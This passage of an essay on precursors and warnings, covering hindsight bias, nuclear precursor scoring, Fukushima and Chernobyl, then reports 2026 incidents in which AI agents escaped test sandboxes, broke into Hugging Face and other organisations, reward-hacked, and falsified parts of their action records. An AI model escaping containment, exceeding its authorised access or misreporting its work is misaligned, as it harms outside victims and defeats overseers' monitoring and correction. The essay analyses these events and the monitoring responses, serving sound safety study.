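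Better attitudes would also have had limited effect without changes in who had the authority to make decisions. A dedicated engineer at Chernobyl who read the designers' letter in 1984 could have repeatedly raised the problem with the rods to his managers, but the plant would still have needed the designers' approval to change the rods.

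## Hindsight, false alarms and warnings that were heeded

One objection to all these explanations is that they start from a disaster and look back for its causes. After a reactor has exploded, it is easy to find the letter that described the fault, but that letter may have arrived among many others about problems that never led to an accident. William Corcoran, a nuclear safety specialist, wrote in the National Academy of Engineering's study that both experts and laypeople can name the precursors of Three Mile Island and Columbia in retrospect, and he wished that people could identify them beforehand.

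Acton and Hibbs identify four cases between 1999 and 2011 in which a flood or earthquake exceeded a plant's design basis without causing a disaster. Two were Blayais and Madras, and the others were earthquakes at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007 and at North Anna in Virginia in August 2011. Every reactor that was running shut down safely, and Acton and Hibbs conclude that plants probably have enough margin to withstand most such events. A TEPCO manager who reviewed the first three cases in 2010 could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

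### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) measured how much knowing an event's outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, though for most of them it was false. All the students estimated the probability of each outcome.

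He ran this experiment six times, with 80 to 100 students each time. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance if they didn't know the result, and 57 per cent if they believed that the British had won. On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger when the outcome was unlikely.

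The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this sentence 5.8, while those who knew no outcome rated it 4.3. Similarly, the pages about tsunamis could stand out to someone who reads TEPCO's files today.

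In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. In a third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome overestimated its probability by 8.7 points. Telling people to ignore the outcome therefore barely reduced its effect. This makes it hard to judge what the RBMK's designers should have realised in 1984.

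Later attempts to repeat the second experiment gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear effect, with a *d* (the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them) of 0.60. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. A database entry on Fischhoff's paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto also studied depressive symptoms and reported the result in nearly the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two failures may come from the same data.

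The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies. With a *d* of 0.39, about 65 per cent of people who know an outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it does.

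We can use Fischhoff's doubling of the odds as a rough correction. Suppose someone now thinks there was an 80 per cent chance that a careful engineer would have recognised the tsunami danger in 2008. Those are odds of four to one, and halving them gives two to one, or 67 per cent. Students' judgements of short passages may be a poor guide to an engineer's judgement of a reactor, but a bias of this size would weaken the case against TEPCO without overturning it.

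The Kurchatov Institute described the rod defect in December 1983, and the Japanese study group worked out in 2006 what a flood would do. Both accounts were written before the disasters, so hindsight can't change their content, but it can distort which documents we select. To know how clear the Kurchatov letter seemed at the time, we would need to know how many equally alarming letters the designers received about faults that never hurt anyone.

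Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." She advised accepting uncertainty and making plans that work without advance knowledge. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to blame people for mistakes in a fallible system without also improving the system.

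### Ranking precursors in advance

One improvement is to score events by a fixed method before anyone knows which ones matter. The American regulator has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. They set the failure probability to 1 for equipment that failed and use the usual probability for everything else.

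A simplified example is a plant with two diesel generators, each of which fails once in 100 tries, and a steam-driven pump that fails once in 50. We assume that the failures are independent and that the core melts only if all three fail. If the grid goes down while all three are in working order, the chance of a meltdown is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50, or two in a million. If one diesel is already broken, the chance is 1/100 × 1/50, or two in 10,000. The two events might look the same from the control room, since the other diesel starts and the lights come back on, but a meltdown was a hundred times more likely in the second.

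The method can also score a fault in equipment that was never needed. Suppose the diesel was broken for 195 days, the grid never failed in that time, and the plant loses grid power once every 30 years on average. The chance of a grid failure in that period was about 1.8 per cent. Multiplying this by the extra risk from the broken diesel gives about 3.5 in a million, which is above the programme's threshold of one in a million. The leaking gasket at FitzPatrick was counted as a precursor in this way because it could have disabled a generator for 195 days.

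For events that interrupt a plant's operation, the threshold is either one in a million or a figure specific to the plant, whichever is higher. The plant's figure is its calculated risk of core damage from permanently losing both the feedwater supply and the condenser, the usual route for removing heat. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024. The fire burned for 41 minutes, and part of the safety equipment lost its outside power. Analysts put the chance of core damage at six in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas four months later did count, although its chance of core damage was lower, at four in a million.

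Analysts examine only a small share of event reports in detail. In 2023, plants filed 138 reports, of which analysts examined 19 in detail, according to Hunter (2024). In 2024, plants filed 165, and analysts examined 24. Nine of those 24 turned out to be precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no report.

From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, none of which led to a damaged core. NEI Magazine puts the American fleet at 95 reactors, so a reactor had a precursor about once every 13 years on average. Treating all 74 as equal warnings would have meant 74 false alarms, but the risk was concentrated in a few of them. Hunter reports that two, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

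The absence of an accident in those ten years is weak evidence of whether the ranking was right. The two most serious precursors each had at least a one in 10,000 chance of core damage, but even if the chance had been one in 1,000 for both, the 74 events together would have caused an accident only about once in 300 such decades. The analysts could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the early models they used for events from 1969 to 1981 were acknowledged to be "less than adequate".

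Still, this kind of score is far more useful than the international scale on which Madras rated zero. Using the American method, analysts would have estimated how likely the core was to melt with nearly all the seawater pumps gone, and that probability would probably have been high enough to attract attention.

### What one precursor should do to the estimated risk

How far a single event should change our minds depends, by Bayes' theorem, on how much more often such an event happens when a flaw exists than when it doesn't. The numbers in this example are invented.

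Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plants have a hidden flaw that gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year. Over ten years, half of the flawed plants (5) have some minor incident, such as water in a generator room. For harmless reasons, 5 per cent of the 990 sound plants (about 50) have the same incident. A plant that has had the incident therefore has about a 5 in 55 chance, or 9 per cent, of having the flaw.

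The incident has made the flaw nine times as likely, but it is still a false alarm in ten cases out of eleven. Engineers who say "this is most likely nothing" are therefore right. Whether they should repair the plant anyway depends on the cost. Assume that the plant will run for another 20 years, that a disaster would cost $100 billion, and that the repair would remove the danger completely.

| | Before the incident | After the incident |
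|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plant has the flaw | 1% | 9% |
| Chance that the flaw causes a disaster within 20 years | 0.18% | 1.7% |
| Average damage that a repair would prevent | $180 million | $1.7 billion |

On these figures, a $10 million set of watertight doors was worth buying before the incident, but a $1 billion seawall was worth buying only afterwards. Waiting two years for a study would cost about $180 million in added risk, unless the plant shut down or took cheap precautions in the meantime.

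The owner can object that 1 per cent is far too high a starting point, since engineers can imagine hundreds of flaws and most plants have none of them. If only one plant in 10,000 has the flaw, the incident raises the chance to one in 1,000. The average damage a repair would prevent then rises from about $2 million to $18 million. At that level the seawall is not worth buying, but the doors are, and they were not before the incident. Cheap repairs can therefore be worth making even when 999 alarms in 1,000 are false.

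A precursor is not evidence of a flaw if it happens as often in sound plants as in flawed ones. The measurements at Ignalina and Chernobyl established the flaw almost beyond doubt, because they showed shutdown rods adding reactivity as they entered the core, which properly designed rods don't do. Only the chance of the dangerous conditions arising was still uncertain. TEPCO's tsunami calculation was weaker evidence, because it depended on an earthquake that might never happen.

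These calculations leave out the harm that a response can do. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus resembling the one then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread at the base. The American government decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of about $135 million. No pandemic came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December. Officials stopped the programme that month because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

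This looks foolish now, partly because hindsight also distorts our view of people who prepared for something that didn't happen. Given what was known about the 1918 flu, making the vaccine was sensible. The decision to start injecting it before the virus had appeared anywhere else was more doubtful. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited, as some experts proposed. The equivalent for a nuclear plant is to fit watertight doors and store spare pumps while specialists argue about how large a tsunami to expect.

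### Warnings that Japanese companies acted on

TEPCO learned from the earthquake that struck its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on 16 July 2007. A transformer burned for about two hours because the shaking had broken the pipes that supplied water for firefighting, and damage to the office building hampered the emergency staff. TEPCO then stationed fire engines at its plants and built emergency centres that could withstand strong earthquakes. The centre at Fukushima Daiichi opened in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami.

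Both changes helped in 2011. The plant's managers directed the response from the new building, and the staff used fire engines to pump water into the damaged reactors. Acton and Hibbs report that staff had to leave the government's emergency headquarters outside the plant because it was so poorly prepared. The new building and the fire engines could not prevent the cores from melting, but bringing the reactors under control would have been even harder without them.

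TEPCO found it easy to act on this warning. The earthquake had happened at its own plant, television had shown the smoke, and the whole industry already took earthquakes seriously. After new guidelines in 2006 and the earthquake a year later, the owners of all Japanese nuclear plants had to recalculate how much shaking their plants might face. But plants that already met the revised standard, such as Fukushima Daiichi, didn't have to be strengthened, even though the higher estimate had reduced their safety margin. Acton and Hibbs contrast this with Chubu Electric, which strengthened its Hamaoka plant to restore the margin although no rule required it.

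The Tokai-2 nuclear plant, about 100 miles south of Fukushima Daiichi, is the closest thing to a test of whether heeding a tsunami warning helps. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published new estimates of tsunami heights on its coast. TEPCO checked Fukushima Daiichi against them and changed nothing, but the Japan Atomic Power Company, which owned Tokai-2, built a higher wall around its seawater pumps. The wall was about 6.1 metres high, and the 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there.

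The company had not finished sealing the holes where pipes entered the two pump pits. Water got into the unsealed pit and disabled a pump that cooled one of the three emergency diesels. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other two diesels kept their cooling. According to Acton and Hibbs, the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without the work. The same wave reached both pits, so the comparison is unusually good evidence that sealing a few pipe openings can protect cooling pumps.

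Several things made the decision easier than TEPCO's. The estimate came from a public authority, so the company could present the wall as a response to new official figures rather than an admission that its own had been wrong. The work was also small, because the plant needed to protect only two pits and not its whole seafront. The prefecture's estimate was only somewhat higher than the existing defences, whereas TEPCO's 2008 calculation implied that its entire site could flood.

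Before Tohoku Electric built the Onagawa plant, early studies suggested a tsunami of about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, argued for a much higher site, and the company chose ground at 14.8 metres. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high and the earthquake had lowered the ground by a metre, so the main site stayed above water by less than a metre.

Moving a planned plant to higher ground costs far less than raising one that is already running, and nobody had yet promised the neighbours that the lower site was safe. The coast near Onagawa, unlike Fukushima's, had also suffered large tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, within living memory or close to it.

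Even so, Onagawa's survival depended partly on luck. Seawater entered a basement at Unit 2 through an opening near the intake and disabled the cooling for two of the unit's emergency diesel generators. One of the plant's five power lines survived the earthquake, so the unit never had to rely on the diesels alone. If the wave had been a metre or two higher, people might now cite Onagawa as a plant whose owner took some precautions but not enough.

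### Whether TEPCO could have prevented the disaster

Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by following good practice elsewhere. They list the measures it could have taken:

- moving the emergency diesels and batteries uphill, or into watertight rooms
- making the connections between the power supplies and the reactors watertight
- protecting the seawater pumps, or providing another way to get rid of heat
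- building dykes and seawalls.

They are more cautious about the forecast. They write that TEPCO "might" have predicted a disaster on this scale, and admit that warning signs are easier to spot afterwards. In January 2011, government seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years at 99 per cent. The earthquake two months later was magnitude 9 and released well over a hundred times as much energy. However, one catalogue lists 12 tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498 that exceeded 10 metres somewhere, or about one every 40 years. Most struck other stretches of coast, but a company could learn from this record that such waves occur, even without a theory of the Japan Trench.

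The tsunami researchers Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu put the case more strongly in a 2015 paper, *The Fukushima accident was preventable*. They thought TEPCO's tsunami calculations contained mistakes that hardly anyone experienced in the field would have made, and pointed out that Onagawa had survived a wave of about the same height.

The courts that cleared the Japanese state doubted that an order to build defences would have saved the plant, and their doubt about seawalls is well founded. In TEPCO's 2008 calculation, the deep flooding was at the ends of the site, and the water in front of Units 1 to 4 stayed below ground level. A wall designed to match this calculation might have been high at the ends and low or absent in the middle, where the sea came in at about 13 metres in 2011. Japan's standard method also covered only the height of the water, not the force of the wave or the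 debris it carried, so even a wall of the right height might have broken.

A wall might also not have been ready in time. In April 2011 Chubu Electric began preparing for an 18-metre seawall at Hamaoka, which it expected to finish in about 20 months, by the end of 2012. At that pace, TEPCO could have completed one in the 33 months between June 2008 and the tsunami. But Chubu decided to make its wall higher and took years longer than planned, even though three reactors had just melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. A company acting on a disputed calculation would probably have moved more slowly.

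Moving the diesels alone would not have been enough either. Most of them depended on the seawater pumps, and the tsunami also swamped the switchboards that would have carried their power to the reactors. Acton and Hibbs acknowledge that even with electricity, the staff could not have sent the heat to the ocean without the seawater pumps. TEPCO had put the diesels low in the buildings to protect them from earthquakes, but safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that the diesels would have been just as secure uphill on a platform built to withstand shaking.

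There is a much stronger case that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster by combining several cheaper measures. Watertight rooms protect equipment whichever side the water comes from and whatever caused the earthquake. Under five metres of water, their doors would have had to withstand about five tonnes per square metre at the bottom, but engineers know how to build such doors. With dry switchboards and an air-cooled generator like the one that saved Units 5 and 6, the staff could have kept pumping water into the reactors and released the heat as steam while they found replacement seawater pumps.

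The three reactors that melted also show how much time partial protection can provide. Acton and Hibbs report TEPCO's and the regulator's estimates, measured from the earthquake.

| Unit | Batteries | Fuel damage began after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flooded | 3 to 4 hours |
| 2 | Flooded | About 77 hours |
| 3 | Worked for about 30 hours | About 43 hours |

Unit 2 lost its batteries but lasted the longest, because its steam-driven cooling system happened to be running when the power failed and kept going. At Unit 1, the operators had turned off the emergency cooling shortly before the tsunami to stop the reactor from cooling too fast, and without instruments they didn't realise for hours that it wasn't working. Dry batteries might have let them discover this in time. But extra hours alone would not have saved the plant, since Units 2 and 3 had more than a day and still melted.

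TEPCO would probably have prevented most or all of the damage if it had started work on watertight rooms and protected pumps in the summer of 2008. If it had built only the wall based on its calculation, the plant would probably still have flooded.

### Whether safer rods would have prevented Chernobyl

The RBMK's owners could clearly have acted in time. Within six weeks of the disaster, they announced a limit on withdrawing control rods that required only adjusting switches.

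Enforcing the limit with a switch also matters. The staff of Unit 4 let the ORM fall below 15 despite a written rule, so they might also have ignored a written limit on withdrawing rods, especially if nobody had explained it. To withdraw the rods past a switch, they would have had to bypass it deliberately. With more absorber left in the core, they might have been unable to overcome the xenon and reach 200 megawatts, in which case they would have had to abandon the test.

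Whether this would have saved the reactor depends on what started the power surge. If the Soviet commission was right that power was steady until the engineer pressed the shutdown button, rods without a column of water beneath them would probably have shut Unit 4 down without an accident. If boiling or a burst channel had already begun to raise the power, rods that took 18 seconds to enter the core might have been too slow to stop it. Either way, the void coefficient would have remained dangerous at every RBMK, and a large pipe break could still have destroyed one later.

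## AI warning shots and the response to the incidents of 2026

The Soviet Union changed its control rods only after a reactor exploded. Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that warning shots will make companies and governments act before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines one as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and "non-existential" means that humanity survives.

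A warning shot has to be public, whereas a precursor event can reveal a flaw without anyone noticing. The term "warning shot" also suggests that somebody will respond.

Early writers on AI risk mostly expected no warning shots. The essay associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and describes it as expecting AI to go quite quickly from seeming fine to causing a catastrophe. The essay argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI systems are much better at some things than others and progress may be slow. Such systems could misbehave visibly while still too limited to do irreparable harm.

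### Why a warning might not be enough

The hope that warning shots will bring action in time depends on five premises:

1. A visible incident happens before a catastrophe.
2. Someone notices the incident and tells the public.
3. The people with power over AI agree on what it means.
4. They are willing to act, even if this costs money or lets a rival get ahead.
5. Their measures are strong enough, and come soon enough, to prevent something worse.

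If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, questioned whether people would agree on what an incident means. Gwern called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on another forum essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that is easy to patch. The essay argues that an incident mostly influences people who have already worked out what it would mean. Its author was ready to treat ChatGPT as a warning after years of thinking about what such a system would imply.

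*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that a convincing incident would have to involve an AI that shows impressive technical ability and is clearly misaligned. It might show misalignment, for example, by subverting security measures in a way that is hard to explain except as an attempt to escape.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that governments would act sensibly even after a very large warning. He used COVID-19 as his test. In early 2021 he had urged others in the effective altruism movement to push for better policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. One aim was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. He thought this should be far easier than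 restraining AI, because governments often fund the laboratories and only a few researchers would lose by a ban, whereas AI companies have enormous economic forces behind them. But no ban came, and the American government kept funding the research.

Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only small and simple government measures, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second was that the advisers who took pandemics seriously may have been too junior in 2021 and will have more influence later. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but thought anyone relying on it has to explain why sensible advisers will be so much more effective in 2041.

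One weakness of his test is that scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so a government that blamed wild animals could reasonably draw a different lesson. Readers who replied to Soares also pointed out that governments had responded strongly to other threats, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Both arguments may be right, because governments could take real action after a warning shot and still do too little.

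Another reader suggested that the leading AI companies might respond to a warning without a change in the law, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years. That suggestion is closer to what happened in 2026.

### The incidents that few people noticed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was not the first alarming incident. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published that August, lists several that people mostly ignored:

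- In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in successful attacks. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
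- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.
- On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described what it thought was the first ransomware attacker to be automated from start to finish.

The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident attracted attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. That is plausible, but the incident also differed from earlier cases. In most of those, a person was using AI to commit a crime, a familiar kind of problem. The closest parallel is Mythos Preview's escape, but nobody outside Anthropic had reported any harm from it. Hugging Face was an outside victim, and it announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

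### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped the sandbox broke into Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and downloaded private code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

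OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate the incident: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

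OpenAI had recorded signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, fixed the problems they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

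The warning was therefore lost at two points, when someone had to pass on the explanation and when someone had to decide whether to act. A team in the company had seen agents communicating in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents had been doing this, or why it mattered. They fixed the compromised service, much as the Soviet ministry could replace a burst tube and keep the other reactors running.

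On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

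OpenAI traced part of the cause to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries a task many times and whatever behavior earned a reward is strengthened. Some agents had earned rewards by cheating, for example by obtaining and copying a program they were supposed to recreate. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for such shortcuts.

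The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

The two investigations differ slightly on the agents' goal. OpenAI emphasised attempts to find solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had answers but believed the scorer would reject them. The agents were wrong about the scorer, so the attack gained them nothing. In either case, this is weaker evidence of misalignment than participants in the LessWrong discussion asked for, because the agents were cheating on a test rather than trying to escape human control permanently. But the attack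 showed that a model can do serious damage to outsiders while pursuing a trivial goal.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April and happened during misconfigured tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

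Anthropic had data on these breaches, but for up to three months nobody recognised what the data showed. It also had a reason to look earlier, since it had disclosed the escape of Mythos Preview in April. The warning was lost at the first step because no one examined the logs, which made them little more useful than an instrument without a recorder. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it disclosed its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

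In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Here, too, the company was slow to recognise the event. It learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks later. Even a few weeks' delay matters, because an organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't check what else the agents reached or change its passwords.

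| Incident | Happened | Company recognised it | Company told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 and 21 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Late July | By 30 July |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |

Other incidents also became public late. In September, Reuters revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which the company's agents had taken over a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 October, Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*) reported that the company had rated two of the four incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

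California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean it attacked anyone. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

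OpenAI had been telling the affected organisations more than it told the public. By late October, it had informed over 100 of these organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This helps them protect themselves, but other AI companies can't learn from incidents that aren't made public.

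### What the companies did

OpenAI began stopping the cybersecurity test on 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the work involving the research model and its close relatives, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

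Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on the July tests. It now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the system knowing what these agents had done, so it might do worse on a different kind of incident.

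Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a major improvement on June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. It also avoids TEPCO's mistake of carrying on as before while specialists studied the danger.

### The incident of 20 September

The new measures were soon tested. On 20 September, an internal research model got limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but no automatic system stopped the run. It continued for about two hours until human reviewers intervened. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes this in its headline as a failed kill switch.

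Detection had clearly improved since July, when the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. Stopping the activity had improved less. If the alert was one of the most severe, two hours was much longer than the 30-minute rule allowed.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after saying it was reviewing incidents from that summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. TechSpot says OpenAI's own incident report instead linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. The dates support this link, because OpenAI later said that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on the day of the escape.

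On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said the agents had found ways to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed.

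The day before, METR and Redwood had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### How much outsiders can check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August, and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. They called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

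The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited what they could establish. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that some of their editing decisions were influenced by a concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's transport accident investigators have.

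In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, but an investigation depends on an accurate record.

In November OpenAI announced a programme that gives four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by the models. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Unlike the August investigation, this programme could help outsiders find a problem before it causes an incident.

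### Are people heeding the warnings?

There is good evidence that AI companies responded faster than nuclear plant owners. OpenAI published a detailed account 36 days after admitting its role, whereas the findings on Leningrad remain unpublished after half a century. Anthropic also examined its own tests because of its rival's accident, while Japanese power companies did not examine their own plants in response to the flood at Blayais. The AI companies' pauses delayed important work, and shelving a finished model gave competitors an opportunity.

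OpenAI's response is also evidence against Gwern's prediction that people would dismiss such an event as a minor bug, because the company responsible called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. But people disagree about what the warning was. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it mainly as a warning that hospitals, utilities and banks need better defences against hackers. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether it would lead to regulation. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

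These interpretations lead to different repairs. A hospital can fix its software without making AI agents less likely to attack it, and an AI company can build a stronger sandbox around a model that still tries to get out.

A warning shot can also attract investment in AI by showing that the technology can break into a well-defended company. The week after OpenAI admitted its role, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios. By September he and the head of Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, but Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The White House's agreement with the companies is not binding.

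The most serious doubt about the response is whether it has dealt with the causes. OpenAI's own investigation found that training had rewarded cheating, which stronger sandboxes and better monitoring do not correct. After the July attack, METR asked companies to investigate what "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

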